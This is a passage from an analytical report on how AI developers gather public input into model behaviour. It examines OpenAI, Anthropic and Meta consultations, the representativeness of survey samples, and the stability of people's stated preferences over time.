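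The lower figure is partly explained by the choice of messages, which were selected to divide people. If 65% of participants prefer one reply and 35% the other, even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice will be wrong for 35% of individuals. The scores matched new participants' choices about as well as those of the people who had written the criteria, which suggests that the criteria didn't just reflect one group's quirks. The core version did almost as well without most of the criteria, at least on these replies, but it lost most of the record of disagreement, which the test wasn't designed to measure.

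Unlike the August study, CoVal gives outsiders a public list of reasons they can check a model's replies against. It doesn't oblige OpenAI to correct any mismatch they find. Hitzig and colleagues say that the criteria represent the participants, not OpenAI, and that a higher score isn't always better, since some criteria may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

### The documents that govern models now

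OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026. Infobae reports that the company invited public comments on the new values and the balance between them, and would use such comments, along with research and experience, to improve later versions. Its account of the rewrite mentions no survey, dialogue or vote. This fits the procedure OpenAI described in March, in which public feedback and collective alignment feed into a document that the company's staff approve.

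In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi writes that the order of authority is fundamentally the same, and that the Spec remains the only source of top-level instructions, which developers and users can't override. The update also removed guidance telling the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described such deletions as retiring detailed style guidance, but thezvi objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. OpenAI could have asked a public sample whether it is a value or a matter of style before changing the text.

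Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models before publishing its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Public input has affected its products at least once, though. In 2024, Anthropic chose a principle about respect for disability rights, which it credited to Collective Constitutional AI, and added it to the constitution for Claude 3.

The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in that experiment, also worked with OpenAI in 2023 to ask about 1,000 Americans which AI risks concerned them most. Meta has used a slower format, the deliberative poll, in the community forums it runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In its 2023 forum on generative AI, more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Their discussions probably produced better-considered advice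 than having people rank replies alone at a computer, but Meta did not have to follow it.

### Constitutions for state-backed models

Several governments are funding "sovereign" language models, national models that don't depend on foreign companies. Using Denmark as their example, Beltoft and colleagues propose that citizens help write these models' constitutions. They argue that a state-backed project's public mandate gives its constitution a democratic legitimacy that a commercial model's constitution lacks. They also argue that companies aren't fully accountable anywhere because they design their models for use everywhere.

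Their constitution would be a "living" one. Commitments based on human rights would stay relatively fixed, while citizens and a deliberative body revised the more practical provisions in regular rounds. The document would state who wrote it and for whom, and would record each provision's source and the reason for including it, so that people could challenge provisions on their merits. It would also keep minority versions, so that an outsider could notice if the same group lost in every round.

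Beltoft and colleagues tested the process against sabotage by simulating it with artificial citizens. The constitution stayed stable when half the citizens had bad intentions, as long as people with good intentions held three quarters of the seats in the deliberative body. This is reassuring about hostile members of the public but much less so about hostile governments, because a minister who could appoint half the deliberative body could sabotage the process without corrupting any citizens. State backing also doesn't guarantee consent, because a government can ignore a public consultation as easily as a company can.

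### Why developers keep a veto

The simplest reason to limit what public input can decide is that a vote can't authorise a company to break privacy law or help with a crime. A majority also shouldn't be able to approve some harmful actions on other people's behalf, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

OpenAI's main argument is that participants can't see some of the risks. Someone may judge a single persuasive message, but the company has to consider millions of them, each adapted to a different voter. OpenAI gives this as an example of a social effect that its survey was not designed to capture. Staff also have to consider whether a model can reliably infer what a user intends, and whether a rule will work in a product.

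These are good reasons for not treating the 2025 survey as binding, but the survey's design created part of the problem. As OpenAI acknowledges, participants judged replies in isolation, without weighing erotica against children's safety, for example. The company did that weighing afterwards, in a review without the participants. The organisers could have told participants about the age-detection errors and asked again. If support had then fallen sharply, the company would have had little to overrule. If support had held up, the disagreement would have been about values, and the company could no longer have justified its refusal by the public's lack of information.

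Some information has to stay secret, such as how people bypass a safeguard. A small group of participants could see it under a confidentiality agreement, much as jurors sometimes hear evidence in closed court, and tell the others whether it supports the company's decision.

A company may also refuse public input out of self-interest. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that one of the company's goals is to protect itself from legal and reputational harm, to keep its "license to operate". This is normal for a business, and a company that lost that license couldn't carry out anyone's objectives. But a risk to OpenAI's reputation isn't necessarily a risk to the public, and the company shouldn't present a refusal made for this reason as a safety decision.

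### Does consultation without power mislead people?

In 1969 the American planning scholar Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation. On the bottom rungs, officials stage exercises to legitimise decisions they have already made. On the middle rungs, which she called tokenism, officials inform and consult people but don't have to act on what they hear. On the top rungs, citizens share power over the decision or hold it themselves. Critics place corporate consultations on the middle rungs at best, arguing that a company can describe its rules as the public's without giving up any control over them.

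OpenAI is open to this charge because it named greater legitimacy as a key goal of the 2025 study and said that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, but then made the decisions itself. In its defence, it released the data and announced what it had refused, which a company that wanted only a rubber stamp would be unlikely to do. OpenAI also acknowledges that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy.

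Beltoft and colleagues see nothing inherently illegitimate in asking for input without promising to act on it, a milder view than Arnstein's word "tokenism" suggests. They object to confusing this with a process that has binding authority, and want every project to state which of the two it is. OpenAI met that standard in its 2023 grant program by announcing from the start that the results wouldn't bind the company.

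Others reply that a private company has no duty to let the public vote on its decisions, just as a newspaper has no duty to let readers elect its editor. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can use Claude or an open model, and elected legislatures can regulate all of them. They also argue that a panel of a thousand recruited people, even if its decisions were binding, would have a weaker claim to speak for the public than a parliament that every citizen can vote for.

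This argument is strongest for matters of taste, such as how chatty a model is, and weaker when a model affects people who aren't customers. A voter who receives targeted propaganda can't avoid it by switching to another chatbot. Legislatures could act, but they rarely write rules as detailed as how a model should answer someone in distress, and it isn't obvious that they should. A company's right to decide also doesn't entitle it to say that the public decided. If OpenAI justified its decisions only by its ownership of the model, it would largely avoid the charge of borrowed legitimacy, but it would also lose much of its reason for running a survey.

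One argument for a binding commitment is that a company is least likely to follow public advice when the public wants something expensive, such as a chatbot that ends conversations sooner. It doesn't need a commitment to adopt changes that cost it nothing. Gabriel's argument that actual endorsement makes a principle legitimate also supports a binding commitment. People can endorse only a text they have seen, and in 2025 nobody outside OpenAI voted on the final wording.

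Revel and Pénigaud, however, warn against making such results binding. A survey of 1,000 people who never heard the opposing arguments is a poor basis for a rule that governs everyone's chatbot. A process would need better samples, more time and repeated results before its results should be binding. A company could begin with narrow questions where a mistake is easy to reverse.

### Degrees of public authority

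Between advice and a binding vote there are several intermediate commitments. The Democracy Levels framework, from Ovadya and several co-authors, grades organisations by how far they have handed decisions to democratic processes. A simpler scale, based on what the company has promised to do with the results, is enough to compare the cases here:

| What the company commits to | Cases |
|---|---|
| Publish its rules and consider whatever feedback it chooses | OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, Anthropic's 2026 constitution |
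| Ask a sample of the public and consider the answers | Meta's community forums, OpenAI's pilot studies |
| Ask, then explain publicly what it refused and why | OpenAI's August 2025 study, though nothing obliged it to explain |
| Adopt the result unless a ground for refusal that it named beforehand applies | none of these companies |
| Adopt the result in every case | none of these companies |

The scale measures participants' authority, not the effect of their input. The 2023 public constitution shaped every stage of one model's training on principles, while the 2025 survey changed a few passages of the Spec. But participants had no more authority in 2023, because the researchers could have abandoned the project at any time.

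The fourth row looks like a realistic next step. Before asking the public, a company could list its grounds for refusal, such as illegality or a specified danger to life, and set a deadline for its answer. It would keep its veto in the cases where the arguments for having one are strongest. An outside body would need to judge whether each refusal fell under one of the listed grounds, because otherwise the company could cite "safety" to refuse anything inconvenient.

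A company that promised to adopt the answers would also have more reason to control the questions. OpenAI chose the messages that participants saw in 2025, and a company bound by the results could ask only questions on which it would accept any answer. Participants would therefore need some say over the agenda, for example the right to add one question to each round. Even then, somebody has to set up the first round. Beltoft and colleagues, citing the political theorist Jon Elster, call this a bootstrapping problem, because a public process can't authorise its own creation before it exists. They want the designers to state who they are, who gave them the job, and who they answer to.

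## Do the objectives represent the public?

In each domain of the mental-health study, about 300 people voted on behalf of all US adults. Whether their votes represent the public depends partly on whether they resembled other US adults, whether the study measured each group's support precisely enough to detect opposition, and whether US adults were the right people to ask.

### Who took part

Konya and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to complete online studies. They matched the sample to US adults on age, gender and political party, and came within a few points on all three. Other traits were further off:

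| Group | Sample | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 6% | 19% |
| Protestant | 31% | 46% |
| No religion | 34% | 24% |
| Middle school education or less | 1% | 10% |
| Household income over $150,000 | 9% | 22% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 29% | 10% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 19% | 52% |

The last row is the most worrying. The sample had little more than a third as many people who are uneasy about AI as a representative sample would, and those people may want chatbots to stay out of mental-health conversations altogether.

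These gaps probably did more harm in the first dialogue, where participants wrote the statements, than in the final vote, because adjusting the votes afterwards can't add a missing statement. If 6% of 300 participants are Hispanic, that is 18 people, while a proportional sample would have had 57. If one Hispanic American in 20 would raise a concern that nobody else would think of, the chance that at least one participant raises it is 60% with 18 people and 95% with 57.

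### What reweighting can correct

Pollsters correct for a skewed sample by reweighting, which means counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. If *q*ₛ is segment *s*'s share of the population and *a*ₛ is its support, the corrected total is

$$A=\sum_s q_s a_s\;\ge\;\min_s a_s$$

Total support is an average across segments, so it can't be lower than support in the least favourable segment. In the domain with the lowest result, that segment gave 92% support. If every segment gave at least that much, reweighting by any one of the measured traits can't bring the total below 92%.

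The next table reweights the sample by attitude to AI. The shares are real and the support figures are invented.

| Attitude to AI | Sample | US adults | Each person counts as | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited | 29% | 10% | 0.3 people | 99% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 51% | 36% | 0.7 people | 98% |
| More concerned | 19% | 52% | 2.8 people | 92% |

Total support falls from 97% to 95%, a small change for such a skewed sample. The correction does cost precision, because 57 worried participants now determine more than half of the result. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measure this cost with the effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally precise answer:

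$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\sum_s q_s^2/p_s}$$

Here *p*ₛ is the segment's share of the sample. For the table above, the sum is about 1.77, so 300 participants give an effective sample size of about 170.

Reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. Everyone in the sample had joined a paid online panel, and people who do that may differ from others of the same age, party and religion. Suppose one adult in ten would join such a panel, and 97% of those people support the objectives but only 80% of everyone else does. True support would be about 82%. Reweighting would still give about 97%, because it can only give more weight to other panel members.

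A gap that large seems unlikely for objectives that few people have reason to oppose. On a disputed question, such as whether a chatbot should ever alert a relative, a much smaller gap could reverse the result. Organisers could check for a gap by giving the same ballot to a few hundred people picked at random from postal addresses.

### How precise are the figures for small segments?

The 92% floor is only as reliable as the estimate for the least favourable segment. With *n* people and support *a*, the usual margin of error is

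$$m=1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

About 33 of the 300 voters would be aged 18 to 24. If 31 of them supported the objectives, support in that group would be 94%, and the usual formula would give a margin of error of about 8 points. The top of that range is above 100%, which is impossible, because the formula works badly for small groups that nearly all agree. An exact calculation gives a range of 80% to 99%.

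Turning the formula around shows how many people the least favourable segment would need for the 3-point margin that Konya and colleagues report:

| Support in the segment | People needed for a 3-point margin |
|---|---|
| 92% | about 310 |
| 94% | about 240 |
| 96% | about 160 |

The first figure is larger than the whole sample. Of the segments whose sizes the study reports, only white participants (about 207) numbered more than 160. By contrast, the 2-point margin for overall support is what one would expect from 300 voters. The margin for the segments therefore looks like a mistake, unless it comes from a method the study doesn't describe.

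It is also unclear which segments the 92% minimum covers. About 1% of the sample was Muslim, or three people in 300, so a single objection among them would have lowered that segment's support to 67%. Either every tiny segment was almost unanimous or the organisers merged or dropped some of them. Applying their 2023 threshold of 100 people per segment would have excluded young adults, Black and Hispanic participants, and everyone more concerned than excited about AI. The 92% minimum would then not apply to the reweighting by attitude to AI, because the group that gains the most weight would have been left out when the minimum was calculated. Publishing each segment's size and vote would settle this.

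As in 2023, segments based on one trait can also hide opposition among people who share several. Suppose 10 of the 300 voters are older, rural and religious, and half of those 10 oppose the objectives while everyone else supports them. If the sample has 105 older people, 65 rural people and 198 religious people, support is 95% among the older, 92% among the rural, 97% among the religious and 98% overall. None of these figures shows that the group of 10 is evenly split. Konya and colleagues could not have found this group anyway, because living in a rural area was not among their nine traits. A proportional sample would need 3,000 voters to include 100 such people.

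### Who was never asked

Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because their pilots without this filter produced poor data, even after they tried to teach participants about the subject. They expected little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but the other 42% is a large part of the population that the filter could have excluded. People who had never discussed AI in 2023 may well use it now, and the public constitution has no input from them. The researchers also couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it.

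In its 2025 study, OpenAI required participants to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. About a third lived in the US, and others in countries including Mexico, Chile and Japan. In those three countries, the requirement probably favoured people with more education and more foreign contacts. OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria introduced selection bias. Translating the messages and replies would have removed the language barrier, but participants in different countries would then have judged slightly different texts.

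The mental-health study had no such filter and explained the subject to everyone at the start. But like the other two, it recruited only adults, although teenagers also use chatbots. Its nine traits also did not include experience of a mental-health crisis. People who have had one will be a minority in a sample that matches the population, so an average can hide how they voted. One more question would have allowed the study to treat them as a segment, and max-min scoring would then have given them the same protection as a political party.

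Several groups could reasonably count as the relevant public. Users have to live with the chatbot's replies, relatives may have to deal with the consequences, and taxpayers fund emergency services. A national sample is a sensible compromise for a product used in one country. A US sample is harder to defend when the chatbot also answers people in Lagos and Jakarta, because Americans would then be choosing objectives for people who had no vote.

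### What the evidence shows about other countries

Global Dialogues is the largest regular attempt to consult the public worldwide. The Collective Intelligence Project has run it on Remesh with participants from Prolific, and holds a new round about every two months. The project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, and its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls the participants "a representative sample of the globe".

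Hadfield, who works at the project, and Konya tested that description on seven rounds of about 1,000 people. Their index compares each group's share of the sample, *p*, with its share of the world's population, *q*:

$$\text{GRI}=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

If two countries have equal populations but 80% of a sample comes from one of them, the score is 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7. In other words, 30% of the places went to the wrong country. The average scores for Global Dialogues were:

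| Traits compared | Score | Best possible with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | – |
| Continent | 0.83 | – |
| Country | 0.60 | – |
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.79 |

The low score in the last row is partly unavoidable, since 1,000 people can't fill 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age. Sample size doesn't explain the urban and rural score, which Hadfield and Konya attribute to the shortage of rural people in online surveys. After reweighting by country, gender and age, an average round is as precise as a random sample of about 189 people, with a margin of error of 7 points instead of 3. When the reweighting is by country and urban or rural home, the equivalent sample is only about 96 people. Both figures cover only the combinations that had at least one participant, because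 reweighting can't correct for groups with no participants.

The World Values Survey, which covers about 40 countries per round, scores lower than Global Dialogues on all three combinations in the table, but it has so many respondents that its effective sample is about 5,700. Regional surveys do well on both measures when Hadfield and Konya compare them only with their own region. A developer might therefore learn more from separate dialogues in a few regions than from one sample spread thinly across the world.

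Age and country also don't account for who uses AI. The project reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly, but this can only describe people like those on the panel, because much of the world's population is offline. The panel's attitudes may be skewed in the same way. Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI*, found that more people were concerned than excited about AI, whereas the American panel in the mental-health study leaned towards excitement.

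Global Dialogues suggests that some regional differences are large. In one round, 36% of participants said an AI had at some point seemed to understand them or to be conscious. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that people in Arabic-speaking regions firmly rejected the idea of AI consciousness, while people in Southern Europe were more open to it. This could matter for an objective such as making the user feel validated, because a chatbot that says it understands might comfort one user and offend another, even if both had voted for the objective.

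Comparisons between individual countries are much weaker. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, the fourth round had 1,052 participants in 68 countries, or about 15 per country. A result of 50% from 15 people has a margin of error of 25 points. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a Remesh study that recruited about 200 people in each of five countries to explore what they valued in a chatbot's replies. Samples of that size would reduce the margin of error to 7 points, but these weren't representative either.

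*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides more detailed evidence. It records conversations in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones, and rated the replies. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. Preferences for models also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, one model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa, another seven places lower in Asia, and a third four places lower in the US. Some of this variation may be noise, since rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a lot.

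PRISM's participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether it should reflect their values, with an average score of 54 and a wide spread on both sides. People can agree on general qualities while disagreeing about values, and this may also be true in the mental-health study. PRISM probably understates the differences between countries because all its participants were English speakers on Prolific.

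Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. Small groups were more likely than large ones to choose a model that suited the population badly, and groups of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the US data, the choices of 100 white participants appeared to suit the whole population better than those of 100 representative participants, but they left non-white people worse off. This complicates the case for representative samples, and it is a good reason to report results by group as well as overall. Even the most popular of the four models had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice.

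### Choosing raters by lottery

Citizens' assemblies use sortition, a lottery with quotas, to select a panel that resembles the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied this method to the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable ratings. They used software to design a lottery over panels of 145 people that matched US adults on seven traits, including religion, education and age. The lottery made the least likely rater's chance of selection as high as possible.

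They used the lottery in two ways. The "hard panel" method draws one panel and trains a model only on its members' ratings. The "soft panel" method keeps everyone but weights each rater by their chance of selection. Suppose a pool has 80 young people and 20 old ones, and a panel of ten needs five of each. A young person's chance is 5/80 and an old person's is 5/20, so each old person counts four times as much. If π*ᵢ* is rater *i*'s chance of selection, *k* is the panel size, and *L*ᵢ measures how badly the model fits that rater's choices, soft training minimises

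$$L_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i=\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{hard}}\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average over all the panels that the lottery could draw.

To compare the resulting models, Sana and colleagues wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles in the public constitution of Huang and colleagues, using GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The same model then ranked the answers by how well they followed the principle. For the largest model they trained, with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

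| Comparison | First model won |
|---|---|
| Hard panel against all raters unweighted | 61.8% |
| Hard panel against PRISM's own representative US sample | 57.6% |
| Soft panel against all raters unweighted | 52.0% |

Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters produce models that better reflect the public's values, but their own equation gives a reason to doubt this. In that equation, the soft method optimises the average of what the hard panels optimise, so if representation caused the improvement, both methods should have gained about the same. Instead, the hard panel gained 12 points over an even split and the soft panel gained 2.

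The amount of data may explain more of the ranking. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the hard panel's model went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the model trained on everyone went through its 57,750 only twice. Models trained on smaller samples also ranked higher, with the 145-person panel first, the 230-person US sample second, and the two models trained on everyone last. Sana and colleagues retrained the first two for fewer steps and got the same order, but the panel's model still went through its data about 12 times. A better control would be a model trained on 145 raters picked at random without quotas. If it did equally well, demographics would not be the explanation. Drawing several panels would show whether this panel's result was due to chance.

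Even the soft panel's small gain may have come from equalizing raters' influence rather than from demographic correction. That method gave each rater a fixed total weight, however many comparisons they had supplied, while the unweighted model gave more weight to raters who supplied more comparisons.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, and no Americans judged the finished models. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the US, and 27 from the UK. A British Protestant with a degree could count toward the quotas for American Protestants and American graduates without sharing either group's views. The quotas covered one trait at a time, so they could miss combinations of traits, as the mental-health study's segments could.

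Reward models, which turn raters' judgments into a training signal, can introduce their own bias. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions implied by seven open reward models with survey answers from different groups of Americans. Some models matched people overall more closely than others, but they tended to match the same groups best, including Southerners and people with less formal education. Developers who recruit a balanced panel should therefore also check whether the trained model fits each group equally well.

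## Do people still hold the same objectives later?

People voted on the mental-health objectives once, in 2024. A company might keep the objectives for years while chatbots, and people's experience of using chatbots, change. Nobody appears to have repeated a collective dialogue or a ratification vote on model behaviour to see whether the result holds. In both the 2023 and 2024 projects, the organisers recruited a new sample for the final vote, but those people voted on a finished text. Their votes show that people who had not helped write the text would endorse it, but not whether they would have written something similar or would endorse it again.

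Global Dialogues comes closest to a repeat. The Collective Intelligence Project designed it to ask a core set of questions in every round to track how views of AI change. But the number of countries varied from about 55 to 65 across the rounds that Hadfield and Konya list, so a difference between two rounds may come from a different mix of people rather than from people changing their minds. The core questions are also about AI and its effects in general, and don't ask people to vote again on a set of objectives.

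Objectives can last in one way and not in another:

| What might last | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A person gives the same answer next week | repeated choices between kidney patients |
| A person's view survives years of using AI | a follow-up of 530 people after 22 months |
| A new sample arrives at the same objectives | none |
| Agreement holds when two objectives conflict | indirect |

### What people thought of their own words 22 months later

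In late 2023, the 1,500 participants in PRISM each wrote a few sentences on how an AI language model should always behave. In September 2025, 530 of them came back for an experiment on personalised chatbots (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). At the end, each participant reread their old text, and 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences.

By the time participants were asked again, the share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%. If their wishes in 2023 had come mainly from not knowing what chatbots were like, we would expect far more of them to have rejected what they wrote.

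However, about two thirds of the original participants are missing from the result. Those who returned were similar to the full group in gender, education and religion, and slightly older. That is reassuring, but people of the same age and religion can differ in how they feel about AI, and someone who had turned against it had less reason to come back for a 52-minute study of chatbots. The figure for the original 1,500 would be 78% if 70% of the missing people would have stood by their texts, and 65% if only half would have.

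The question also made it easy to agree. People like to seem consistent, and the texts were short, averaging 40 words according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which advises reading them as "top of mind" preferences. Someone who had asked for an honest, polite AI would have little reason to object to that later. Showing half the participants a stranger's text would have been a useful control. If, say, 80% of that half had said the text represented their preferences too, the 92% would mostly show that such texts are easy to agree with.

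Participants could then edit their text until it matched their current preferences, and 248 of them (47%) did. On average, they added, deleted or replaced 121 characters. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, but a typical text of 40 words has only about 240 characters, so the average edit was about half as long as the text. The edits ranged from corrected spelling to dropped rules, new exceptions and limits such as not acting as a therapist. Many people seem to have still agreed with the gist of what they wrote but wanted to change part of it.

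A language model also sorted the wishes in the texts into 20 topics. Only one topic became significantly more common, the wish for guidance tailored to the user, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%. This comparison probably understates how much people changed, because more than half of the 2025 texts were unchanged from 2023. Asking people to write a new text before they saw the old one would have been a harder test of whether their objectives had stayed the same.

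### Changing answers within two weeks

Some people's answers change over time because they have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random answers on some issues.

The most careful tests with moral questions are about who should get a donated kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose between pairs of invented patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everybody favoured the same patient, and 86 to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. Participants took longer over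 the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the difference.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with 404 participants who completed three to five sessions. The researchers described each patient by eight features, including years of life gained, child dependents and past violent crimes. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. They did so more often on harder pairs, such as those where four features favoured one patient and four favoured the other.

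Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would give their more common answer about 66% of the time, so 80% consistency is far from firm. If a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, two surveys will get different answers from that person 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

A changed answer doesn't necessarily mean changed values. Keswani and colleagues describe a person's choice between patients *A* and *B* with a model in which

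$$P(\text{choose }A)=\sigma\Big(\sum_F \beta_F\,(A_F-B_F)\Big)$$

Here *A*_F and *B*_F are the two patients' values on feature *F*, β_F is the weight this person gives that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability, as it did for predicted votes. If the total is 3, the person chooses *A* 95% of the time. If it is 0.5, they choose *A* only 62% of the time. A person will therefore often switch answers on close calls even if their values, represented by these weights, never change.

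To look for real changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session and checked how often one session's model made the same predictions as another's. They then split the participants at the median, both on how steady their answers were and on how steady their models were:

| | Steadier models | Less steady models |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
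| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with unsteady answers but steady models seem to have been choosing between options they valued about equally. The 153 in the last cell weighted features noticeably differently from session to session, which could mean that their values changed or that they answered erratically. Because the split is at the median, the table can't show how many people are unstable in absolute terms.

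Part of the shift between models is also measurement error. Boerstler and colleagues had a computer apply one fixed rule to all the cases, and models fitted to its different sessions agreed 89% of the time, compared with 80% for real people. So more than half of the apparent disagreement between a person's sessions could arise even if that person always applied the same rule.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to distinguish legitimate change from noise. Participants with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and someone would have to ask them to find out which. A developer should follow their later choices in the first case and their earlier ones in the second.

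The kidney results apply to general objectives only by analogy. "The user avoids impulsive actions" resembles an easy pair because nearly all the considerations favor one side, so support for it would probably last from week to week. Whether a chatbot should alert a relative is more like a hard pair. The participants also chose between hypothetical patients, and the studies lasted days, so the studies can't show whether people's choices stay the same over years.

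Noise in individual answers does less harm to a group's result. Suppose 60 people in 100 favour an alert, 40 oppose it, and everyone gives the opposite answer 15% of the time. About 57 would vote in favour in both a first and a second vote, although the majority would include different people each time. Noise is a bigger problem for developers who train models on individual ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Weak preferences may be the least reliable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of replies again after three days, and the "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of their tests.

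### Do views formed in discussion last?

Views people form in a discussion may fade afterwards. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed up a deliberative poll in which 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. By the end of the weekend, Democrats and Republicans had moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals. Ten months later, in the middle of an election campaign, participants' positions had moved much of the way back. When participants were compared with 844 people who had not attended, the remaining change largely disappeared.

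A later event had more lasting effects. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room* describes online discussions about voting and elections in June 2023. The lab's follow-up study, *America in One Room*, gives the participants' views before, just after and about three months later:

| Statement | Before | Just after | Three months later | Change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
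| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75% | 92% | 85% | 10 of 17 points |
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions after prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 8 of 15 points |
| *Don't* let party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% | 10 of 23 points |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 7 of 7 points |

Most of these changes in opinion were about half as large after three months. Changes probably lasted less well overall, because the study singles out proposals on which the change was still statistically significant at that point, so it would leave out any on which opinion had returned to its starting point.

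Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading is natural and doesn't undermine a deliberative poll as a form of consultation, because the poll is meant to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh. This is convincing for a single decision, but less so for a chatbot's default behaviour, which people have to live with long after they have forgotten the arguments. A follow-up could remind participants of the original arguments before asking whether they still support the objectives. People who return to their earlier view had probably just forgotten the reasons for it, while people who still disagree have changed their minds.

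The fading of opinion changes may matter less for the mental-health objectives, because an hour of reading and voting probably changed few people's views. If participants mostly held their views beforehand, the bigger risk is that the public's attitudes to AI will shift.

### A steady total can hide changes underneath

The best long-run data on those attitudes come from Pew's repeated surveys of US adults. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share of people who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

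| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Overall concern didn't change between 2023 and 2026, but it rose by 13 points among the youngest adults and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Bridging scores depend on the least favourable segment, so they can go out of date even when overall support stays the same. A company that repeated a vote and published only the total would miss these shifts within groups.

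Using chatbots can also change what people want from them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Participants reported growing dependence on AI, while their positive and negative attitudes towards it both weakened.

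These findings complicate any repeat vote. If a chatbot encourages people to rely on it for comfort, its users may later vote for objectives that allow this, and the company could cite the vote as approval. Organisers could at least report the results for heavy and light users separately. This would show whether approval came mainly from people whom the product might have changed, though not which group's view is better.

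### Do general objectives last because they say less?

Objectives will probably outlast rules, because rules depend on predictions, which go out of date. For example, "give the user a helpline number" might become poor advice if the chatbot could connect the user to a counsellor directly, but "the user takes positive action" would still make sense as an objective. Experts could then write a new rule without asking the public again.

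A general objective also keeps its support because it rules out so little. Gita, the invented voter who weighed a user's safety against the user's control, narrowly favoured alerting a relative. Suppose that two years later the weight she gives control has doubled, from 0.3 to 0.6. Her score for the alert then falls from +0.08 to −0.04, so she opposes it. She would still vote for both objectives, so repeating the original ballot would show no change.

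The meaning of the words can shift too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any consistency test, even if others take it to mean "supportive". Similarly, "positive action" might come to include letting an AI agent act on the user's behalf, even if the level of support doesn't change.

The little evidence that exists doesn't suggest that making a goal more general keeps support for it from fading. In the 2023 election discussions, the goal that everyone who wants to vote can do so was the most general item in the table and had the highest support throughout. But support for it fell 7 points in three months, the same drop as for the specific proposal on felony convictions.

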